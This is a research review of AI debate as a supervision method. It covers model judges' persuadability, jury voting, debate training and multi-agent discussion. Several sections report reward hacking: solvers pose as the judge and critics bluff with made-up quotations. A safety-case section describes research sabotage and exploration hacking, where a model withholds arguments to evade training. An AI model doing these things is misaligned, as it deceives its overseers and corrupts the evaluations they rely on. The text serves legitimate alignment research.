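### Models that know the answer beforehand

When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models, most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. The table shows some of the results, with the human group for comparison.

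| Judge | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 37% fewer |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% fewer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% more |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11% more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 43% more |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 90% more |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, are statistically significant. The others could be chance.

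Debate raised people's accuracy by about three times as many percentage points as GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2 got only 15 answers in 100 wrong without debate, and debate removed a larger share of its errors than of people's. Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most seven points, even from a perfect debate. Claude Sonnet 4 with no debate was right far more often than people who had read one, so comparing gains alone makes people look like better judges than they are.

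The models' knowledge also limits what we can conclude about supervision from these results. The facts were probably in their training data, so they had little to learn from the debate. The model judge in the experiment by Khan and colleagues had much more to learn because it couldn't read the story. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it has to overturn an existing belief.

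The researchers suggest that a judge can be too similar to the debaters to benefit from a debate, or too weak to follow it. This would explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, a close relative of the debaters, and for Gemma-3-4B, which ended up about as accurate as guessing. They call this tentative because they didn't directly vary the gap in ability between judge and debaters.

To study models that start out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a true or false general belief. Debate often pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its initial belief. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, however, rose from 4% to 20% with the false belief, and from 50% to 60% overall.

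A model told to believe something may not respond to evidence as a mistaken person would. The judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its assigned view may just have given more weight to the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues got a more favorable result with a similar method. After debates, model judges with humanlike backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for model judges without them and 70.1% for human judges. The two studies used different questions, models and instructions, and it isn't clear which of these explains the better result.

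### When the better advocate wins

In June 2026, The Irish Times (*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*) and Legal Futures (*Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*) reported that AI judges were easy to sway in simulated court cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026) describe the research more fully in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*.

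The researchers used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In each case at least one of the real judges had dissented, which the researchers took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about it. Four models of different ability wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judges, some of them the same model set to reason for different lengths of time, then read the facts and one argument from each side and decided who should win. They reached about 24,000 verdicts.

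Each advocate model appeared on either side at random, so the merits of the cases should even out and each model should win about half the time. For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from an even split:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' win counts, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25.

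Every judge favored the stronger advocates. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and roughly 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time.

This doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong, because the cases had no agreed answer. A judge is supposed to respond to a better argument, and a better advocate may have raised a point that the judge would otherwise have missed. Suttle and Lillis found some sign of this. When two copies of a model argued against each other, the copy that had a summary of the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight tests, though usually by a small margin.

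The model judges only partly agreed with two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments. Both the models and the graduates rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least convincing, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs, so their rankings are a shaky standard for evaluating the model judges.

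### Stubborn judges and random ones

A judge that is hard to sway may have good judgment, or it may be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, seemed the least persuadable of all. But when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, it changed its verdict 58% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. It also reversed its original decision 82% of the time when it read only an argument against that decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 11% of the swapped trials and 7 to 11% of the one-sided ones, so its resistance looks more like real judgment.

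For the other judges, swapping the order changed between 14% and 38% of verdicts. These trials used the strongest and weakest advocates, whose difference in quality should have been easiest to see. Only eight of the 20 judges consistently favored one position, with three preferring the side that came first and five the side that came second. The rest changed verdicts when the order was swapped but didn't consistently favor either position.

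Experimenters often show a judge both orders and average the results, as Khan and colleagues did. This removes a consistent preference for one position from the average, but someone who relies on a single verdict still can't tell whether swapping the order would have changed it. The debate format can also add an order effect. In earlier work by Carro and colleagues, the judge tended to favor the second speaker when that speaker could read the first speech of the round, so the team later had both debaters write at the same time.

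A debater who added arguments to impress one model judge could lose votes with another. The advocate who made more separate arguments won 55 to 59% of the time with the four Qwen judges, but only 43 to 45% with Gemini 3 Pro. Longer speeches seemed to help with the human readers of Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

A judge's verdict also depends on how an objection is presented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11% of the time when it reread the case with an argument for the other side, but 55% of the time when the same argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In a debate, two speakers disagree with each other, so the judge has no single user to please. This gives debate an advantage over a conversation with one adviser, even if the debaters provide no better evidence.

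### Mistakes that a debater can aim for

Michael and colleagues examined the wrong verdicts that human judges reached after debates. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had played on a false intuition, and in 13%, the judge had relied on superficial behavior. A verdict could have more than one cause.

Models make similar mistakes. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates from their 2024 study in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, their strongest judge, got a logic question wrong. The judge made a logical error in 11 of them, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. (The discussion of critics in "What a judge can learn from the debaters" covers judges that fail to check claims.) In another 12 debates, about common misconceptions, half of the mistakes came from ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater interpreted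 in its own favor.

Judges can also make most of their errors by accepting wrong solutions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, such mistakes made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats.

As the misread ledger entry showed, a predictable error is much more dangerous than a random one, because a debater can steer the whole dispute toward it. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that a varied jury may reduce the risk.

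A jury needs members who make different mistakes. If three judges each misread a different entry, the two who read entry 700 correctly will outvote the one who didn't. If all three misread it, adding four more judges with the same flaw won't help. This matters more in training because convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task, as Kenton and colleagues note in connection with their 2026 study (see "Training models to debate").

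### Voting without talking

Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then

P = 3p² − 2p³

If three judges independently choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. With seven such judges, the figure rises to about 71%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only about 35% of the time. Voting therefore helps only if the judges are right more often than not.

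After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three. The members of each group had read the same debate and hadn't influenced one another's verdicts. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it.

Most of that rise comes from the debate itself. Across the three conditions from which Carro and colleagues drew the groups, about 59% of people were right after reading a debate. The formula predicts that a vote among three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time, close to the groups' actual result. Voting therefore seems to have added about four points.

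The human experiments also tested weighted voting, in which each vote counts in proportion to the judge's stated confidence. If two judges choose A with confidences of 40 and 45 and a third chooses B with 95, A wins an ordinary vote and B wins a weighted one. Weighted votes were right in 65.3% of groups after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. This was the highest accuracy in these experiments, but it beat ordinary voting by only two groups out of 72.

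Voting brought no measurable benefit to panels of AI judges. Each panel had three or seven judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 instructed to hold either true or false general beliefs. In half of the panels, the majority held the false belief. Since the judges mostly kept to their assigned beliefs, the vote usually preserved the majority's error, and larger panels did no better. The experiment shows what happens when most of a jury shares a mistake, but it is weak evidence about juries whose members differ.

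### Talking it over

Discussion helped human judges less than voting did. Carro and colleagues had 127 people read a debate and then discuss it in small chat groups, with a neutral coordinator who ended the discussion after three to ten minutes. 80 of them were right before the discussion and 79 after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

In another condition, 105 people each talked with two models that argued for opposite statements. The number who were right rose from 57 to 60, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by about five points. People in both conditions became more confident but not measurably more accurate, as they had after consultancy.

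In three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time during discussion, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%, mainly because panels with a well-informed majority did worse.

In these three-member panels without forced agreement, minority judges with the true general belief gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer only 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive when the judges are otherwise alike, but they also allow that models may be less likely to give up an assigned belief when it is false.

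Varied panels, which combined five different models and gave the judges different demographic backgrounds, did better. In varied panels of seven, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after discussion, while in panels of seven copies accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Judges in the varied panels whose answer was in the minority were more likely to adopt a correct answer than to abandon one. Since Carro and colleagues changed both the models and the backgrounds, we can't tell which change helped. They also never tried voting with varied panels, although independent votes from different models would be the most direct test of the case for juries.

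Judges may also disagree with one another. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that a panel of AI judges scoring 60 debates between models was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions. The researchers decided not to rely on the panel for their main findings. A useful jury will sometimes disagree, since members who always agree add nothing to one another, but without known answers, a split vote doesn't show which members are right.

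Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements and didn't know what the judges believed, so they weren't looking for the panels' weaknesses. A debater that could choose its claims freely might find a mistake that most of the judges share, even on a varied panel.

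## Training models to debate

Training can uncover such shared mistakes even when no one is looking for them, because it reinforces whatever earns a high reward. When the reward is a judge's verdict, training may reinforce correct answers or tricks that work on that particular judge. Debate training adds an opponent in the hope that tricks will no longer earn a high reward.

Early experiments trained debaters on reading questions with two possible answers. Radhakrishnan reported on such work at Anthropic in 2023. A year later, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* claimed the first significant gain in judges' accuracy from this kind of training and reported that the Anthropic work had not produced one. In both experiments, debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the researchers could measure whether judges chose better, but not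 whether the models' own answers improved. In newer experiments, the model answers freely and the researchers measure how often it is right.

### How eight votes become a reward

The fullest test so far is the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in which one model both solves a mathematics problem and critiques the solution. The judge is a weaker model that stays fixed during training.

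The judge votes eight times on each exchange, and the votes can differ because its output is partly random. The solver's reward r is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is 1 − r, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If six of the eight votes favor the solver, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

A single reward of 0.75 is hard to interpret without others to compare it with, so the training program picks one turn, generates several versions of it, and plays each one through to a verdict. Suppose it keeps the solution above and generates a second critique, after which only three of the eight votes favor the solver. The second critique gets a reward of 0.625 and the first gets 0.25, so training makes critiques like the second more likely. In other rounds, the program compares several solutions instead. One model plays both roles, so both kinds of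 comparison change it.

After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the solver's first answer from the debate. They use the critic to make the solver's reward more accurate, and would accept a critic that lies as long as the solver's answers are correct.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

The solver and critic were a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them on its own. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. Half of the problems were used for training, and the results come from the other half.

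Kenton and colleagues first trained the solver with the judge alone. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to add comments posing as the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

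To follow the judge's reliability during training, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and TN is the number of wrong ones it rejects. FP counts wrong solutions accepted, and FN counts correct ones rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The selective judge from the earlier example, who accepted 50 of 70 correct solutions and rejected 20 of 30 wrong ones, would score 0.36.

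Without a critic, the MCC fell steadily. With one, it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

The last row is roughly the best any judge could achieve. Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the first row and the last, or 45% of the gap. That percentage is uncertain because the last row comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

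What happened after the peak matters more than the two-point lead. The experimenters could locate the baseline's peak only because they had the answers. A developer without them would see the reward rising and keep training past the peak, so 72.6% overstates how well the method without a critic would do in practice. With debate, the choice of when to stop training matters less.

Debate also took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Two less demanding remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the solver learned to fool it even faster. When the solver had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and soon fell.

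### Why the critic needed a word limit

These results depend on limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, with the limit varying by run. The critic's private reasoning could be any length, but the critic lost reward in proportion to how far its written critique exceeded the limit. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because this judge was biased toward long speeches. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues explain in their post about the study. A likely reason is that when the critic always wins, correct and wrong solutions both earn almost no reward, so the solver can't learn to prefer correct ones.

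The critic also has the advantage of going second. It can tailor its attack to the solution, whereas the solver has to write something that will survive any attack.

The limit made the critic less dominant but did not make it honest. One version of the critic had instructions to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic instructed to find the strongest evidence against the solution. Some of its objections were fair, such as pointing out a skipped step, but others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number could be complex. It also used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution.

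Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. A word limit is a crude restriction that removes one known weakness of one judge but also stops the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. That may not matter much on competition problems, where the critic can often describe a bad step in one sentence, but it could be a serious problem when the debate is about a long research report.

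Short critiques can exploit other weaknesses too. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver was allowed a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained it almost as well as the normal judge did without one. A rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge. The finding that a single critique is usually enough (see "What a judge can learn from the debaters") may not hold when training has taught the critic to bluff and the judge can't check its claims.

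The judge can also slow an honest critic's training. In a separate test, the researchers used known answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

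### A misled judge can still train a better solver

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with results that look less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. Carro and colleagues give a similar summary and call the exploitation of judges an open challenge.

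The solver can improve even as the judge gets worse, provided correct solutions still receive more reward than wrong ones. These invented figures give an example.

| Critic | Votes for a correct solution | Votes for a wrong solution | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only to real errors | 85% | 30% | 55 points |
| Attacks everything, often successfully | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
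| Wins whatever the solution | 1% | 1% | None |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct solutions, so its verdicts are nearly useless for checking whether a particular answer is right, but they still give the solver an incentive to be correct. In the third row, the verdicts don't provide that incentive. Debate training can therefore succeed even when its transcripts are untrustworthy, which is acceptable if developers keep only the solver, but not if they also want to show users the debate.

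Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to task difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions before training, so they limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so their models could still improve in both roles.

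That explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also used different models, judges and training methods. The word limit may matter as much as the difficulty, since the DeepMind critic had no word limit and hacked its judge.

### Does the critic need training too?

Debate was originally proposed in the hope that two debaters would improve by competing with each other. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, tests whether this competition is necessary. They used best-of-n sampling to imitate the pressure of training without training anything, as Khan and colleagues had done for speeches, and favored the solutions that did best with the judge.

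If a pool contains N solutions and r is a solution's rank, counting up from the worst, the chance that a best-of-n draw selects it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the judge's favorite has an 18% chance of being selected, while a middle-ranked solution has about a 0.03% chance. The same formula, with the ranking reversed, favors the critiques that most damage a solution. Researchers can thus apply selection pressure to the solver, the critic or both. Generating 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique produces about 52,500 pieces of writing and costs roughly $500 per question.

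The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the tasks were programming, formal proofs and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On the programming problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal further improved the programs and puzzle solutions but made the proofs worse. Selecting for the most damaging critiques, rather than using an ordinary critic, made no measurable difference to the solver's accuracy.

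Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. In their preliminary runs, fixed critics did no better than no critic.

The disagreement may arise partly because best-of-n selection treats every question separately, while in real training a model can learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. The solver's ability to please the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical ability did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems. A solver that posed as the judge in nearly every solution had learned such a trick. Arcadia's method could not have produced it, and a fixed critic might never learn to expose it.

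The Arcadia experiment was also small, with 28 questions in the main analysis, and its debaters couldn't reason privately before writing. Critics sometimes listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding the real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt the critics. The researchers call the question of training the critic unresolved.

### How far a better judge helps

Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) argues that using a better judge instead of a critic won't solve the problem, because a judge without the correct answer can only assess whether a solution looks right. In that work, training on a judge's approval made wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. When the reward came from matching the correct answer, approval and accuracy didn't diverge. If a model is right 90% of the time, the judge's approval can exceed the model's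 accuracy by at most ten points, so hacking is most dangerous on tasks that the model usually gets wrong.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters. Two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems with no critic, in 12 pairings with different judges. Wang calculated how far each judge had been fooled:

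h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training, and FPR is the share it accepted later. With the smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, so h was about 0.37. The table shows the smaller model's results with five of its judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | h | Accuracy, before and after |
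|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45% and 99% | 0.98 | 33% and 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% and 86% | 0.82 | 33% and 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% and 47% | 0.37 | 33% and 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 28% and 76% | 0.67 | 33% and 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 27% and 89% | 0.85 | 33% and 21% |

Within the Qwen family, larger judges were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Even the best judge came to accept nearly half of all wrong answers from a model about a fifteenth of its size. It once approved a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. No pairing of judge and model clearly made the model more accurate. Using known answers improved the larger model by about five points but didn't measurably help the smaller one, so the judges can explain the smaller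 model's losses but not its lack of gains.

Wang also asked whether hacking depends on the judge's own quality or on its lead over the model in training. In one comparison, the judge with the larger lead was half fooled after 26 training steps, while a better judge with a smaller lead was half fooled after 90. This suggests that quality matters more, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the model they judged, so the results provide little evidence about debate's intended use, in which the judge is weaker.

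### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what it would take to rely on debate training for safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The system works in a data center with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data center. The argument has four parts.

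| What must be true | What the training experiments show |
|---|---|
| Neither debater could do much better by playing differently | Play settled down after about 40% of training, but nobody checked for strategies the debaters avoided |
| Debaters who play that well are almost always correct | Accuracy levelled off near 75% on mathematics, with a model as judge |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low in use | No evidence |
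| The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm | No evidence, since this depends on the setting |

Kenton and colleagues had solvers play against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Newer versions eventually stopped winning consistently more often than older ones, which suggests that learning had levelled off. But a debater can also stop improving because it avoids some winning moves, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. A model might withhold a counterargument to keep people from learning of it, so training would never reward its use. Buhl and colleagues require evidence that this isn't happening, but say that nobody yet knows how to get it.

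In the closest test, a mild one, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and once wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then raised its accuracy to about the usual peak, because correct answers earned more reward. This happened without a critic too, so the improvement can't be attributed to debate. An instruction is also easier to train away than a goal the model has acquired and is hiding. The researchers left hidden goals for later work.

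The second part of the safety case assumes that errors neither side can find don't win debates, that small errors in judgment don't change the final answer, and that the judges don't make too many systematic mistakes. Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate for the first assumption. The mathematics experiment doesn't test this method, because its debaters never split a claim into parts. The judge had to rule on the whole answer, and if it noticed a flaw in the reasoning, it might have to solve the problem itself to check the final answer. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou did train language models with this method, on long-text tasks with checkable answers. They present the result as a case of misaligned incentives, even though they had matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

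The judges are the weakest point. Buhl and colleagues want a model that imitates human judges, and expect random errors to cancel out during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harm other errors can do. In its model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. For any number d above 1, the paper constructs a problem on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but a number proportional to d × k if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, each wrong verdict can add on the order of 20 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, a wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. This result doesn't refute the claim about random errors, because it covers worst cases in which the wrong verdicts come at the most harmful moments, but the errors aren't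 random when a debater steers the judge toward the judge's weaknesses.

Lechner and colleagues also describe problems that two opponents can never learn to solve, but that two cooperating debaters can learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters can choose arguments that reveal how the judge decides, instead of each trying to win the current round as opponents do.

The last two parts of the safety case concern what happens after training. Buhl and colleagues would keep debating and retraining while the system is in use, and would accept a finished paper only if it passed several debates in a row. They assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, then ask whether the system could make enough errors to succeed at sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions and the system takes 200 actions before each reset. The system would make two errors on average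 at an error rate of 1%, and 50 at a rate of 25%, which is roughly how often the DeepMind solver still got its mathematics problems wrong.

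## Models that discuss until they agree, or vote

The main risk in a multi-model discussion is that the models settle on the same mistake, since there is no judge for them to mislead. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure in which each model answers alone, then spends a fixed number of rounds reading the others' answers and revising its own. The models usually agree by the end, and if they don't, the most common answer becomes the final answer.

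In one of the paper's examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of a model reaches a total of 225 gems by guessing. A second calculates that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems including the diamonds. After reading this, the first copy adopts the number of rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another exchange, both give the correct answer, 595.

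Discussion can also produce a right answer that nobody started with, which a vote cannot do because it only chooses among answers already given. In another example, a computer restarts 40% of the way through downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. The restart takes 20 minutes, and the download then begins again from zero. ChatGPT first answers that the download takes 120 minutes in total, and Google's Bard answers 100. After reading Bard's answer, ChatGPT corrects itself to 160 minutes, which is right.

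### The early gains

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of discussion. On 100 arithmetic problems, one copy was right 67% of the time, a vote among three copies 69%, and a discussion 82%. On 100 school mathematics problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, respectively.

These comparisons favored discussion because three copies that each answer at least twice produce six or more answers, while the vote used only three. The scoring may also have hurt the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that the program that extracted final answers from the models' text could mark a correct answer wrong because it didn't recognize the format. They scored a newer model on school mathematics with the original method, and discussion beat voting by 75% to 67%. When they told the models to write their final answers in a fixed format, voting won by 94%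 to 89%. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore have come from giving models another chance to write an answer the program could read.

A fairer comparison is self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues compared it with three methods that involve an exchange, using GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions. Those methods didn't reliably do better, and they usually cost more.

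The results also depended heavily on settings such as the number of rounds and the wording of the instructions. Smit and colleagues therefore chose each method's settings on some sets of questions and measured its accuracy on another, since a user with new questions would also have to choose settings in advance. On medical questions, self-consistency was one of the two best methods, neither of which involved an exchange between models. On the other questions, a single model did better than most of the methods that used several answers.

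Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (also known as *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*). They tested five methods with four models on nine sets of questions, allowing about six model calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini, the methods beat a plain request for an answer in 34 of 45 cases, so the early gains were real. But the plain request was a weak baseline. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" still takes only one call, and none of the five methods significantly beat the resulting answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

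On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.1% with self-consistency, 80.7% with one step-by-step answer and 74.7% with Du and colleagues' procedure. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it did best with Du and colleagues' procedure, scoring 75.4%, compared with 74.0% with self-consistency and 72.9% with one step-by-step answer.

### The arithmetic of a vote

The formula for a majority of three independent judges also applies to models. If three models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, without any discussion. If they share every error, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single model.

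Real groups fall between these extremes. The next table uses Choi and colleagues' results for five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The third column is a calculation of how often at least three of the five would be right if their errors were independent.

| Questions | One copy | Majority of five, if errors were independent | Actual vote of five | Vote after two rounds of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
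| Arithmetic | 81% | 95% | 99% | 76% |
| School mathematics | 87% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| Medicine | 79% | 93% | 79% | 81% |
| Common sense | 82% | 95% | 83% | 86% |

On arithmetic, the vote did even better than the calculation suggests. Copies that make mistakes tend to give different wrong numbers, so two matching correct answers can win without a majority. On medical questions, the vote improved accuracy very little, because five copies of one model mostly get the same questions wrong.

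Across all seven question sets, one copy averaged 72.1%, the vote 76.9% and the best form of discussion 73.8%. The vote used five answers per question, and the discussion used 15. With Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, one copy averaged 62.0%, the vote 72.4% and the best form of discussion 69.9%.

The results varied by task. With Qwen, voting's entire average lead over the discussion in the table came from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five sets, discussion was level with voting or ahead by one to three points, which could be chance. With Llama, voting led on five of the seven sets.

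Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, give a formula for the effect of shared errors on a panel:

V = ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

K is the number of models, ε is the error rate of each, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. V is the variance, across questions, of the share of votes that are wrong. It shows how quickly extra models stop helping, though it doesn't measure the majority's accuracy.

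With an error rate of 30%, V is 0.21 for one model and 0.07 for three independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, three models reduce V only to 0.14, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.105. Two independent models also have a V of 0.105, so a panel with ρ = 0.5 is never steadier than two independent models, however large it is.

Laddha and colleagues tested this on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which were given the reference answer and had to mark other models' solutions as correct or incorrect. The best single model, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member panels drawn from the top five models was right 89.61% of the time.

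Discussion did worse than voting. Groups of three gave separate verdicts, then criticized and revised them for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. No group matched its strongest member working alone:

| Group | Accuracy after discussion | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
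| Best group of different models | 84.52% | 87.81% |

This comparison is demanding for the mixed group, since users don't always know which model is strongest. The result covers only small models, one discussion format and yes-or-no verdicts, which give models little to discuss.

### Why talking may leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why discussion adds so little to voting. They model discussion as a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present one. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, since it goes up and down but on average stays the same.

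In a small version of this mathematical model, each of three language models has a bag with seven white balls for the right answer and three black balls for a wrong one. A language model answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 70% of the time. Everyone then sees all three answers, and each language model adds one ball of the matching color to its bag for every answer it sees, including its own.

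On average, 70% of the three answers are right, so each bag gains 2.1 white balls and ends up with 9.1 white balls out of 13. That is still 70%. In a particular discussion, the share of white balls may rise to 10 out of 13 if everyone was right, or fall to 7 out of 13 if everyone was wrong. These changes cancel out on average:

E[pₜ] = (pS + Np) / (S + N) = p

Here p is each model's current chance of being right, S is the number of balls in its bag, and N is the number of answers it reads. The top line is the number of white balls already in the bag plus the expected number gained.

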